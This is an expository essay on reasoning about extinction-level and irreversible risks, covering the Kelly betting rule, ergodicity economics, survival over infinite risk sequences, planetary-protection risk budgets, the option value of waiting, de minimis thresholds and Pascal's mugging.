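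Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet on a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time, and a win doubles the stake. The gambler puts everything on heads, twenty times in a row. Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, so the expected wealth after twenty bets is

$100 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ $3,834

The gambler's expected wealth after twenty tosses is 38 times the starting $100. But the gambler loses everything unless all twenty tosses land on heads, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. In that case the gambler has about $105 million.

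If a million people played this way and agreed to share their winnings, about 37 would win and everyone would receive the average, roughly $3,800. Humanity can't collect the average this way because it has no such group to pool its winnings with.

### Staking only part of the money

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly worked out how a gambler can profit from good odds without being ruined. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a noisy private wire before the bookmakers do, so some of the messages are wrong. Betting everything on each message maximises expected wealth, but a gambler who does this indefinitely will go broke with probability one. Kelly instead looked for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

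If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth each time, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. With the 60% coin, about 60% of a long series of bets will be wins, so the growth rate per bet approaches

*G* = 0.6 × log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × log(1 − *f*)

This rate is highest when a slightly larger stake would add as much through wins as it takes away through losses:

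0.6 / (1 + *f*) = 0.4 / (1 − *f*)

The solution is *f* = 0.2, so the gambler should stake 20% of current wealth each time. For any even-money bet, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The table shows how different stakes perform over twenty bets for a gambler who starts with $100. The median result has twelve wins and eight losses.

| Share staked on each bet | Expected wealth | Median result |
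|---|---|---|
| 10% | $149 | $135 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $219 | $150 |
| 40% | $466 | $95 |
| 100% | $3,834 | $0 |

Raising the stake increases expected wealth, but above 20% it lowers median wealth. At a 40% stake, a gambler with favourable odds and ordinary luck loses money.

People don't find this rule by instinct. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with a 60% chance of heads. Most were students of economics and finance or young finance professionals. They could keep their winnings, up to $250. Betting a steady 10% to 20% of their money on heads each toss would have reached that limit about 95% of the time, but only 21% of players reached it. Another 28% went bust, and 18 players bet everything on a single toss. The players may have been more careless with a small gift than they would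 be with their savings.

Kelly stated that his rule requires the gambler to be able to reinvest his profits and vary the size of his bets. In his example, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week, and who cannot reinvest his winnings, should maximise his expected winnings each week. Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

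Neither condition helps with extinction, because humanity can't keep 80% of its people out of reach of a dangerous experiment. Kelly's rule also can't rank humanity's options. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any gamble with some chance of total loss scores minus infinity and the rule rejects it, whatever the prize. Humanity runs some risk of extinction whatever it does, so every option would get that score.

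### The dispute over time averages

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) argue that decision theory went wrong by averaging over possible outcomes as though they all happened. A person lives through only one sequence of events, so they propose judging a gamble by how fast wealth would grow over time if the person kept taking it.

In one example, a fair coin toss raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% per toss, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a 10% loss. If players start with $100 each, their average wealth after 100 tosses is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and only about 14% of players are ahead.

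Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity "ergodic" if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over a long time in a single case. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, but its growth rate is. The growth rate averages about −5% per toss, so they would refuse the game, and they see no need for a utility function to explain why. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Peters and Alexander Adamou's later textbook on this approach, *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics*, opens with the same coin.

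Economists reply that expected utility already handles such cases. If a gambler's utility is the square root of wealth, staking everything on the 60% coin lowers expected utility to 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 times its current level, so the gambler refuses even the first bet. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) add in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* that expected utility can guide a choice even if nobody ever receives the average, over time or across parallel worlds.

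They also give an example in which maximising growth is a terrible rule. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each run for three rounds. The first divides the money by 1,000 every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies the money by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000. The second process gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, but maximising growth means choosing the first. The second has a lower average growth rate because the logarithm gives enormous weight to differences between tiny amounts of money.

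Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows that when an investor divides money between shares and a safe asset, the growth rule gives the same answer as expected utility with logarithmic utility. A more cautious investor should hold less in shares. Suppose shares return 7% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%. The growth rule recommends borrowing to invest 125% of one's wealth in shares, but an investor who is three times as risk averse should hold about 42%. Toda objects that the growth rule has produced few other testable predictions. The argument has continued in *Econ Journal Watch*, where eleven defenders of the approach replied to two critics. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, the critics concluded that their objections remained unanswered.

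Samuelson had made the economists' case decades earlier, in a 1979 article titled *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*. He conceded that a gambler who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up ahead of him in a long enough game, but he still preferred to follow his own taste for risk. Being ahead most of the time doesn't determine how much someone should mind the rare cases in which they end up far behind.

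These rare cases can matter more as the series gets longer, so a long horizon is no reason to ignore an unlikely disaster. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) studied people who choose a policy once and live with its results for a very long time. They found that the choice with the highest expected utility usually depends on one or two very unlikely runs of luck. Moderately cautious people should plan for an unusually lucky run, and very cautious people for an unusually unlucky one. The model also covers populations that grow or shrink at random, where ruin means extinction.

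The economists have the stronger position on terminal gambles. Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods were not developed for a coin toss after which the player "will drop dead". Expected utility can handle such a toss, but only after someone decides how bad death is compared with the other outcomes. A person who cares only about expected money would still stake everything twenty times. Peters and Gell-Mann are right, though, that few gambles are isolated. They point out that someone who loses a house can't bet it again, so the loss includes every later opportunity.

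### When can something survive forever?

People who face a danger every year have a lasting chance of survival only if the annual risk keeps falling fast enough.

Let *p*₁ be the chance of a terminal loss in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year for those who survive the first, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

As long as no single year is certain to be fatal, the chance of having survived every year so far stays above some fixed positive number if the yearly risks have a finite sum, and approaches zero if they don't.

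First, suppose that the sum of the risks grows without limit. For any probability *p*, 1 − *p* is at most *e*⁻ᵖ, where *e* is about 2.718. Multiplying these inequalities together shows that the chance of survival is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the risks. As the sum grows, this upper limit approaches zero, so the chance of survival does too.

Now suppose that the sum is finite. For two risks *a* and *b*,

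(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + *ab* ≥ 1 − (*a* + *b*)

Repeating this step shows that the chance of surviving any number of risks is at least 1 minus their sum. Because the total is finite, after some year the remaining risks add up to less than ½, so the chance of surviving all of them is at least ½. The chance of surviving the earlier years is also above zero, because there are only finitely many. Multiplying the two chances gives a positive chance of surviving forever.

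Three sequences of risks that are easy to calculate exactly show the difference:

| Risk in each period | Sum of all the risks | Chance of surviving 99 periods | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, … | infinite | about 1 in 2.3 trillion | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | infinite | 1 in 100 | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | about 0.64 | 50.5% | 50% |

The second sequence falls towards zero, but not quickly enough.

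In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) applies this reasoning to computer files, species and civilisations. Suppose each hard drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year. Someone starts with a file on one drive, adds a copy on another drive every year and replaces any that fail, so the file is lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. The file then has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. This works only if the drives fail independently. If one event, such as a giant comet impact, has any constant yearly chance of destroying them all, the chance of lasting forever is zero again.

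### Fixed limits and single gambles

If the actual risk of extinction stays at any fixed yearly limit above zero, humanity will eventually go extinct. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year would leave humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for a billion years. At Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year for people alive today, the total risk over that period would be only 1 in a million. A low enough fixed limit can therefore keep the total risk small for any period people care about, if it covers all the dangers together.

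The people who run one dangerous project can easily overlook the others. Suppose the directors of 1,000 laboratories each approve one experiment with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity. Together, the experiments create a 9.5% chance of extinction. A rule that permits one of these experiments permits all of them, so a regulator has to judge the rule by the combined risk of the whole series.

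A director might correctly object that this experiment adds a risk of only 1 in 10,000, whatever anyone else does. But accepting this argument could perversely let everyone use everyone else's recklessness as an excuse, because the more reckless people expect others to be, the less their own gamble seems to matter. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last about ten more centuries, and an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 today would shorten that expected future by about one year. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 centuries, and the same extra risk would shorten that future by about a century.

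### Sharing out a total

One alternative is to fix a total risk in advance and divide it among all the projects that will ever run. By the inequality in the proof, if the shares add up to no more than 1%, the chance of surviving all the projects is at least 99%. The number of projects can be unlimited if the shares shrink fast enough. For example, projects in the first century could use half of the total risk, those in the second a quarter, those in the third an eighth, and so on.

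Space scientists tried a budget of this kind for Mars. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. If microbes from Earth spread across Mars, nobody could remove them, and scientists might never learn whether Mars had life of its own. That loss would end the search for native Martian life, though it would not end humanity.

In the mid-1960s the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman calculated the acceptable contamination risk for each spacecraft from a limit for the whole programme of exploration. They wanted a 99.9% chance that scientists could finish looking for life before microbes from Earth spoiled the evidence, which left a risk of 1 in 1,000 for all missions combined. If sixty landers shared this equally, each could have a risk of about 1 in 60,000. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international body that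 sets planetary protection policy, later adopted the same total and divided it among the countries exploring space.

*A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) describes the formula that engineers used to check whether a mission kept within its limit. They start with the number of organisms on the spacecraft at launch and multiply it by five fractions:

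- the share that survives sterilisation
- the chance that an organism reaches the surface
- the chance of an impact
- the chance that the organism gets out into the environment
- the chance that it then grows

For example, suppose a lander carries 300,000 organisms and sterilisation leaves 1 in 10,000 of them alive, or 30. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the surface, the landing itself is certain, 1 in 100 organisms escapes from the spacecraft and 1 in 10,000 of those grows, the result is

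30 × 1/10 × 1 × 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁶

This is about 1 in 330,000, well within a share of 1 in 60,000. But nobody had tested whether microbes from Earth could grow on Mars, so the last fraction, the chance of growth, was a guess. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the risk would be a hundred times higher, and the lander would use nearly a third of the risk budget for all sixty missions. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk* reports a threshold of 1 in 10,000, in use since the Viking missions of the 1970s, and applies it to the chance of growth.

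COSPAR moved away from the shared budget in the 1980s. It sorted missions into categories and, for Mars landers, relied mainly on limits on the number of bacterial spores aboard. For Jupiter's moon Europa, which has an ocean under its ice, it kept a probability limit but applied it to each mission, allowing at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the ocean. Ten missions at this limit would have a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, and a hundred about 1 in 100. Missions with astronauts would be harder to keep within any budget, because astronauts carry microbes and may deliberately bring more to grow food or make materials.

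Samples brought back from space could contaminate Earth. According to *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (2019), COSPAR's policy strongly recommends a chance below 1 in a million that a returned sample contains even one unsterilised particle 10 nanometres or more across. Ten nanometres is far smaller than a typical bacterium. The second part of the *Assessment* explains that the limit applies to "unrestricted" returns, which do not need special containment. The *Assessment* is about samples from the moons of Mars, where asteroid impacts on the planet might have thrown microbes.

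The limit is stricter than capping the chance of disaster at 1 in a million, because a particle might contain no life, or only harmless life. But like the limit for Europa, it applies to each mission separately. Engineers have used a similar figure as a design target for the containers that would hold samples from Mars itself.

No mission has yet had to use such containment. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) notes that COSPAR's category for restricted returns, V(r), had never been used. It predicted that the first restricted returns would come from Mars, on a joint American and European mission and China's Tianwen-3. Congress then declined to fund NASA's existing Mars Sample Return programme in the 2026 budget, so China may be the first to apply the rules.

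Budgets have another weakness that better estimates can't fix. People who survive a risky period can argue that the risks they have already run no longer count, and give themselves a new budget. Every later generation could argue the same, and if each one took a new 1% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 100 generations would be 37%. A budget limits the total risk only if later decision-makers accept that their predecessors have already used part of it.

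### The value of waiting

Another way to reduce the risk is to delay an irreversible act until more is known about it. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) analysed this for the development of wild land, and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the argument in a two-period model.

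Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years, and the flooding can't be undone. Building now brings a benefit of $10 million in the first ten years. The dam's value after that depends on what lives in the valley. There is a 50% chance that the wildlife is common, in which case the dam is worth another $60 million, and a 50% chance that the valley contains something irreplaceable, in which case flooding it causes a net loss of $40 million. Biologists will know which is true in ten years.

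| Choice | Common wildlife | Irreplaceable wildlife | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $70 million | −$30 million | $20 million |
| Wait, then decide with the biologists' answer | $60 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Wait, then build without an answer | $60 million | −$40 million | $10 million |

A government that waits can cancel the dam if the biologists find something irreplaceable. Waiting costs $10 million in lost benefits and avoids a 50% chance of losing $40 million, so the government comes out $10 million ahead on average. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out this gain because it replaces the uncertain future with its average. It compares only the first and third rows, which makes building now look better.

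Fisher measures the value of the information as the difference between what waiting is worth with an answer and without one, which is $20 million here. Environmental economists call this "quasi-option value". It can't be negative, because a government that learns something can always ignore it. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the calculation uses only expected amounts of money. Fisher shows that the same mathematics applies to a company that can postpone building a factory until it knows the price of its product.

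The OECD lists three conditions for this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the biologists will learn nothing new in ten years, the third condition fails, waiting is worth only $10 million, and the government should build now. Even if they do learn more, waiting may be no better than building now. If their answer will be wrong one time in five, both are worth $20 million.

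Waiting can also be dangerous or irreversible. If the dam would protect a town from floods, and a flood during the ten years would cost $60 million, the government should build now if the chance of a flood in that time exceeds 1 in 6. Waiting can also eliminate an option permanently, as when a species dies out before anyone agrees on how to save it.

The same comparison applies when the possible loss is extinction. Suppose a new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity when people first use it, but would permanently remove another extinction risk of 1 in a million per year. Ten years of research would reduce the technology's risk to 1 in 10,000. Waiting would lower that risk by 9 in 10,000 and add only 1 in 100,000 from ten more years of the other danger, so humanity should wait. If the other danger were greater than about 9 in 100,000 per year, using the technology immediately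 would be safer. If research could not reduce the technology's risk at all, waiting would only expose humanity to the other danger for ten more years.

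## Can a probability be small enough to ignore?

The calculations behind risk budgets and the value of waiting give some weight to every probability, however small, but in daily life people ignore many small risks. Someone driving to a shop for a missing ingredient rarely considers that the trip might kill a pedestrian. Risk analysts call the level below which a risk is too small to count a de minimis threshold, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

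A de minimis threshold sets which risks can be left out of a decision, whereas a limit on acceptable risk applies to risks that have been weighed. For example, a patient may weigh a high risk of side effects and accept it because the medicine does enough good.

### From Buffon to Borel

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon put the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) explain in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* that Buffon's mortality tables gave a 56-year-old man about this chance of dying on any given day, and such a man does not fear that he will die today. He called a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 a "moral certainty", good enough to act on. Buffon reserved "physical certainty" for events like the next sunrise. Based on 6,000 years of sunrises, the accepted age of the Earth at the time, he put the odds of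 another at 2 to the power of 2,189,999 to one.

Buffon applied his threshold to the St Petersburg game, as the mathematician Nicholas Bernoulli had suggested in a letter of 1728. A player tosses a coin until it lands on heads. The prize is one écu if this happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half an écu to the expected value:

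½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + …

The sum is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Ignoring outcomes with a probability below 1 in 10,000 leaves only the first thirteen terms, which make the game worth 6.5 écus. When Buffon had a child play it 2,048 times, the average prize was 4.91 écus.

In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, the historian Edward Gibbon agreed that people ignore such risks, but thought their courage was "the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He imagined a public lottery that chose one of 10,000 ticket holders for immediate death, and doubted that any of them would feel perfectly easy. If the 56-year-old ignored his daily risk of 1 in 10,000 every morning, he would never make a will, even though the risk adds up to 3.6% over a year.

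Later mathematicians used negligible probabilities to explain how probability theory relates to the world. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), the idea that a very improbable event will not happen goes back to Jacob Bernoulli, Nicholas's uncle. In 1843 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot argued that only this idea connects the theory to observation. Under the theory, a fair coin will very probably land on heads about half the time in a long series of tosses. This becomes a definite prediction only if people treat the improbable alternatives as impossible.

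According to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1939 that a probability of 10⁻⁶ is negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. Borel held a strong version of Cournot's principle, under which an improbable event singled out in advance will not happen on a single trial. Other writers claimed only that such events happen very rarely over many trials, from which nothing definite follows about a gamble taken once. Critics in the German-speaking world, such as Emanuel Czuber, objected that any event with a probability above zero can happen.

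Even the strong version is only about what to expect, so it doesn't settle what to do. A homeowner can be confident that the house will not burn down this year and still sensibly insure it. It is also unclear which of Borel's scales applies to a danger that threatens everyone. A 10⁻⁷ chance that an experiment kills all of humanity is negligible on the human scale but 100 million times the threshold on the terrestrial scale.

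### Four definitions of a negligible risk

In 2002, the philosopher Martin Peterson compared four definitions of a de minimis risk. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) reviews and rejects all four.

On the simplest definition, a risk is de minimis if its probability falls below a specific number, such as the one in a million that American cancer regulators made familiar. Peterson objects that any such number is arbitrary. It is hard to explain why people should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million.

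Under the non-detectability definition, a risk is de minimis if nobody could later establish scientifically whether the harm had happened. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed the problem with three imaginary substances, each of which raises the risk of death by half a percentage point. Among 1,000 people exposed to each substance, the expected deaths are:

| Substance | Deaths without exposure | Deaths with exposure | What investigators can establish |
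|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 0 | 5 | Who the victims were |
| B | 10 | 15 | That about five of the fifteen died from exposure, but not which five |
| C | 100 | 105 | Nothing, because chance variation hides the extra deaths |

Each substance kills five people, so it would be strange to ignore only C. Even more strangely, a literal reading of the definition would make every risk of human extinction negligible, because nobody would be left to establish that the harm had happened.

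The natural-occurrence definition lets people ignore a man-made risk that is no more probable than the same type of risk in nature. The asteroid test for new extinction risks relies on a similar comparison. But some natural risks are serious, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from rock into houses, and some man-made risks have no natural counterpart.

Peterson himself preferred a vague threshold. He thought a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² was clearly negligible, even if people might never agree about 10⁻⁶, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a risk is negligible depends on how many people bear it. In a population of 10²⁰, a 10⁻¹² risk to each person would mean 100 million expected deaths. Among 100 people, even a 10⁻⁴ risk to each would probably kill nobody. They conclude that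 any threshold, exact or vague, has to vary with the context.

### Who should apply the threshold?

A threshold that depends on context creates a dilemma. Suppose a regulator lets any community of up to 1,000 people ignore a risk of death of 1 in a million per person. A new chemical would impose this risk on 10 million people, who live in 10,000 villages of 1,000. The rule allows each village council to ignore the risk. But if they all do, together they ignore an expected ten deaths and a chance above 99.99% that at least one person dies.

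Lundgren and Stefánsson assume that a certain death is not negligible. The regulator should therefore apply the threshold to the whole population, including people the chemical will affect decades from now. The regulator must also allow for chemicals that other officials will approve later, since many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. Nobody can predict all this, so a rule meant to simplify decisions becomes impossible to use. If officials could choose whether to apply the threshold locally or nationally, they would reach contradictory verdicts on the same chemical.

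This may demand too much of regulators. Concorde's regulators handled a similar problem by assuming that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A chemicals regulator could likewise assume that people will face 1,000 similar substances and make the threshold 1,000 times stricter. The threshold would be too lax if this guess was too low, so somebody would have to keep counting the substances.

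Lundgren and Stefánsson raise another objection, against rules that let people ignore small risks completely. Suppose an analyst must rank two paints for a playground purely by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that paint B can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. In the table, a higher number means a better outcome, and state 3 is the unlikely case in which a child with this condition uses the playground.

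| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If state 3 falls below the threshold, the analyst must rank the paints equally. But A is at least as good as B in every state and better in one. Decision theorists say that A "statewise dominates" B, and most of them think a rational person would never choose a dominated option. The rule would likewise allow a company to turn down a free safety device.

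Letting ignored risks break ties would be a simple repair, and the analyst would then pick paint A. This works only when the options are otherwise equal. If paint A cost a penny more and cost mattered, there would be no tie, and the analyst would have to choose the paint that can cause cancer.

### Shortcuts for busy officials

Thresholds may be useful because nobody can consider everything. In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the American law professor Adler takes this defence seriously but finds it incomplete. He shows that thresholds are widespread in US regulation and not always low. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold back the "100-year flood" but not larger floods, which have a combined chance of 1% a year. The chance of at least one such larger flood over thirty years is 26%.

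Adler argues that a decision-maker with unlimited powers of reasoning would have no use for a threshold. If *p* is the probability of a disaster, the expected value of an action is

*p* × (expected value if the disaster happens) + (1 − *p*) × (expected value if it doesn't)

As *p* shrinks, the disaster gradually matters less, but a threshold introduces a sudden jump. Suppose a laboratory ignores extinction risks below 1 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, cutting a risk from 1.01 to 0.99 in a million saves an expected 160 lives, but the laboratory would count about 8,080 because it would treat the remaining risk as zero. It would then see no reason to eliminate that remaining risk, even though doing so would save another 7,920 expected lives.

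Officials can't list every possible outcome, let alone give each one a probability. A de minimis test, which quickly screens out small risks, leaves them more time for larger ones. But saving time isn't enough to justify a shortcut, since tossing a coin would save even more. To find out whether a shortcut saves more than it loses, officials would need to know what the full analysis would have recommended, and the only sure way to know is to carry it out. Adler concludes that some de minimis tests are probably justified but that nobody has a good method for telling which ones.

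Adler also considers whether a fixed threshold might keep biased or careless officials in check. A court can easily verify that a driver was under the speed limit, but verifying that a chemical's risk is under 1 in a million is much harder because experts dispute the estimate.

The argument that there isn't enough time to study every small risk is weakest for extinction risks. Few projects could plausibly end humanity, and a year of work by a team of specialists is very little when 8 billion lives are at stake. Screening out small probabilities makes more sense for an agency with thousands of food additives to review.

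Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, respond that the debate has relied too heavily on probabilities. They also consider approaches to risk that focus on uncertainty and on how much analysts know. They defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", as quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren's (2022) reply, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

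The strength of the evidence matters. A person might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they have tested thoroughly and to a coin they know has either two heads or two tails, but they know far more about the first coin. A cautious regulator might therefore ignore a 10⁻⁷ risk only if good evidence supported the figure. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued that requiring good evidence would not fix the principle. Wherever the evidence is good enough to apply a threshold, village councils can still collectively ignore a near-certain death, and analysts can rank the two paints equally.

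### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Smith, a philosopher at Edinburgh, agrees in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) that thresholds based on probability fail, but still thinks people may ignore some risks. He gives the example of a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the homeowner must consider the risk of asbestos. But if the homeowner lists blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the homeowner may ignore both. By describing the dust from drilling in enough detail, the homeowner could push every possible outcome below the threshold and so ignore them all.

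Smith also imagines a lottery that kills an innocent person if one marked ticket comes up. With enough tickets, the chance of death is lower than on a short drive to a pharmacy. Most people would make the drive to cure a friend's headache, but would refuse to hold the lottery for the same purpose, however many tickets it had.

Smith argues that a fatal accident on a short drive would be abnormal because something must have gone wrong, such as the brakes failing or the driver fainting. The marked ticket needs no special explanation, because it could come up as easily as any other. Smith therefore proposes that people may ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes and calculate expected utility from the ordinary probabilities of the rest. This also solves the asbestos problem. An outcome that can happen in two ways is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so splitting a non-negligible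 outcome can't make both parts negligible.

Smith acknowledges a difficulty with this feature. Suppose twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof will collapse if any one fails. If each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of collapse is 18%. But if engineers have tested every support, each failure would be abnormal, and so would the collapse. Someone deciding whether to live under the roof might then be free to ignore the 18% risk.

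Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, raise three objections. The first is that the playground problem returns if the child's condition is abnormal instead of rare. The second is that some abnormal dangers are cheap to deal with. Addison's disease, for example, can kill but is inexpensive to treat. The third is that the worst outcomes are sometimes the most abnormal. Extreme radon levels in a building are more abnormal and more dangerous than moderate ones, so people could end up ignoring the levels that would harm them most.

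Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers the playground objection by letting expected utility break ties. In response to the other objections, Smith stresses that whether a possibility is abnormal depends on the evidence. A traveller with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of early Lyme disease when booking a trip, but a bite would change that. Knowing that building materials usually release little radon doesn't make a high level abnormal; it would be abnormal only if those particular materials had passed tests.

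Under the reply about radon, developers couldn't ignore the danger of an untested technology, because a disaster would need no special explanation. But once they had tested it thoroughly, they might be free to ignore even a remaining 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, which amounts to 8 million expected deaths. They could also repeat the gamble any number of times, because on Smith's account abnormal risks, like those of the twenty supports, don't add up.

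### One risk that everyone shares

The dilemma about local and national decisions works differently when everyone faces the same danger. If a single event has a 10⁻⁷ chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800, but the chance that anyone dies is only 10⁻⁷. That chance is the same for a village, a country or the whole world, so combining their risks doesn't make a death nearly certain.

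An objection to ignoring this risk therefore has to rest on the stakes or on how often people take such gambles. The argument from the stakes is simpler. Some writers define a de minimis risk by its expected harm instead of its probability, and 800 expected deaths would not be negligible under any sensible definition of this kind.

The number of gambles matters only if it is very large. A hundred experiments, each with an independent 10⁻⁷ risk of causing human extinction, have a combined risk of about 1 in 100,000. It takes 10 million to reach a 63% chance of extinction and 46 million to reach 99%. Humanity may never run that many such experiments, so if the only objection to them were that repetition makes disaster nearly certain, each laboratory could carry on.

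In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances among common mistakes in moral arithmetic. He allowed that people may reasonably ignore a tiny chance when few others are at stake and it arises only occasionally, but not when it could affect very many people or when they will take it very many times. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignored any chance of 1 in a million. If each of many components had that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe would come fairly soon. With 1,000 such components in each of 100 reactors, a catastrophe would happen about every ten days.

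Parfit's engineers take their gamble 100,000 times a day, while a laboratory might take a 10⁻⁷ gamble with humanity only once. Parfit's point about stakes still applies to the laboratory, but without any limit it can justify some very strange choices.

### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Smith describes a stranger who demands your wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't rule it out. If there is a 1 in a billion chance that he would kill all 8 billion people, refusing means eight expected deaths. HSE valued preventing one death at £1.65 million, so preventing eight would be worth about £13 million, and the expected-value calculation favours handing over the wallet.

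If you think 1 in a billion is far too high, you can lower the probability, but each time you do, the stranger can raise the stakes. At 1 in a trillion, the expected loss is still about £13,000. At 10⁻¹⁵ it is £13, so you could refuse if your wallet held more than that. But the stranger could add that the war would also prevent future generations from existing. With the 10¹⁷ future lives that Kent calculated, the expected loss at 10⁻¹⁵ is 100 lives, or £165 million. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging, and they call a theory "fanatical" if a large enough prize can always make up for a tiny probability.

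A defender of expected utility can reply that paying might be just as likely to cause a war, for example if the stranger spent the money on weapons. The two tiny chances would then cancel out. But an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence, and with stakes this large, even a minute difference between the chances could determine whether paying has the higher expected utility.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Someone who maximised expected utility could give everything to muggers who promise enormous rewards, or stake it all on a St Petersburg game, and almost certainly end up with nothing. People have only one life, he argues, so they shouldn't spend it pursuing such unlikely prizes. He lets the threshold vary between people, within reason.

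Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Suppose a donor can either help a few people for certain or take a tiny chance of helping an astronomical number. Wilkinson shows that if the donor rejects fanaticism, the right choice can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which neither option affects, because uncertainty about the value of the rest of history can change how the options compare. The donor may also refuse the long shot while knowing that they would prefer it whatever they learned about history.

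In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how a series of reasonable trades can lead to a fanatical choice. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten times as many years in return for multiplying the chance of getting them by 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does every later trade on the same terms.

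| Trades made | Chance of surviving | Years of life if successful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1,000 | about 37% | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die at once. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. A "reckless" theory implies that the whole series of trades is worth making. A "timid" theory implies that the person should stop at some point and refuse an arbitrarily large gain because it would slightly reduce their chance of success. The third kind of theory gives up transitivity, so that each trade is worth making but the whole series is not. Monton's threshold makes a theory timid, while Wilkinson would accept recklessness.

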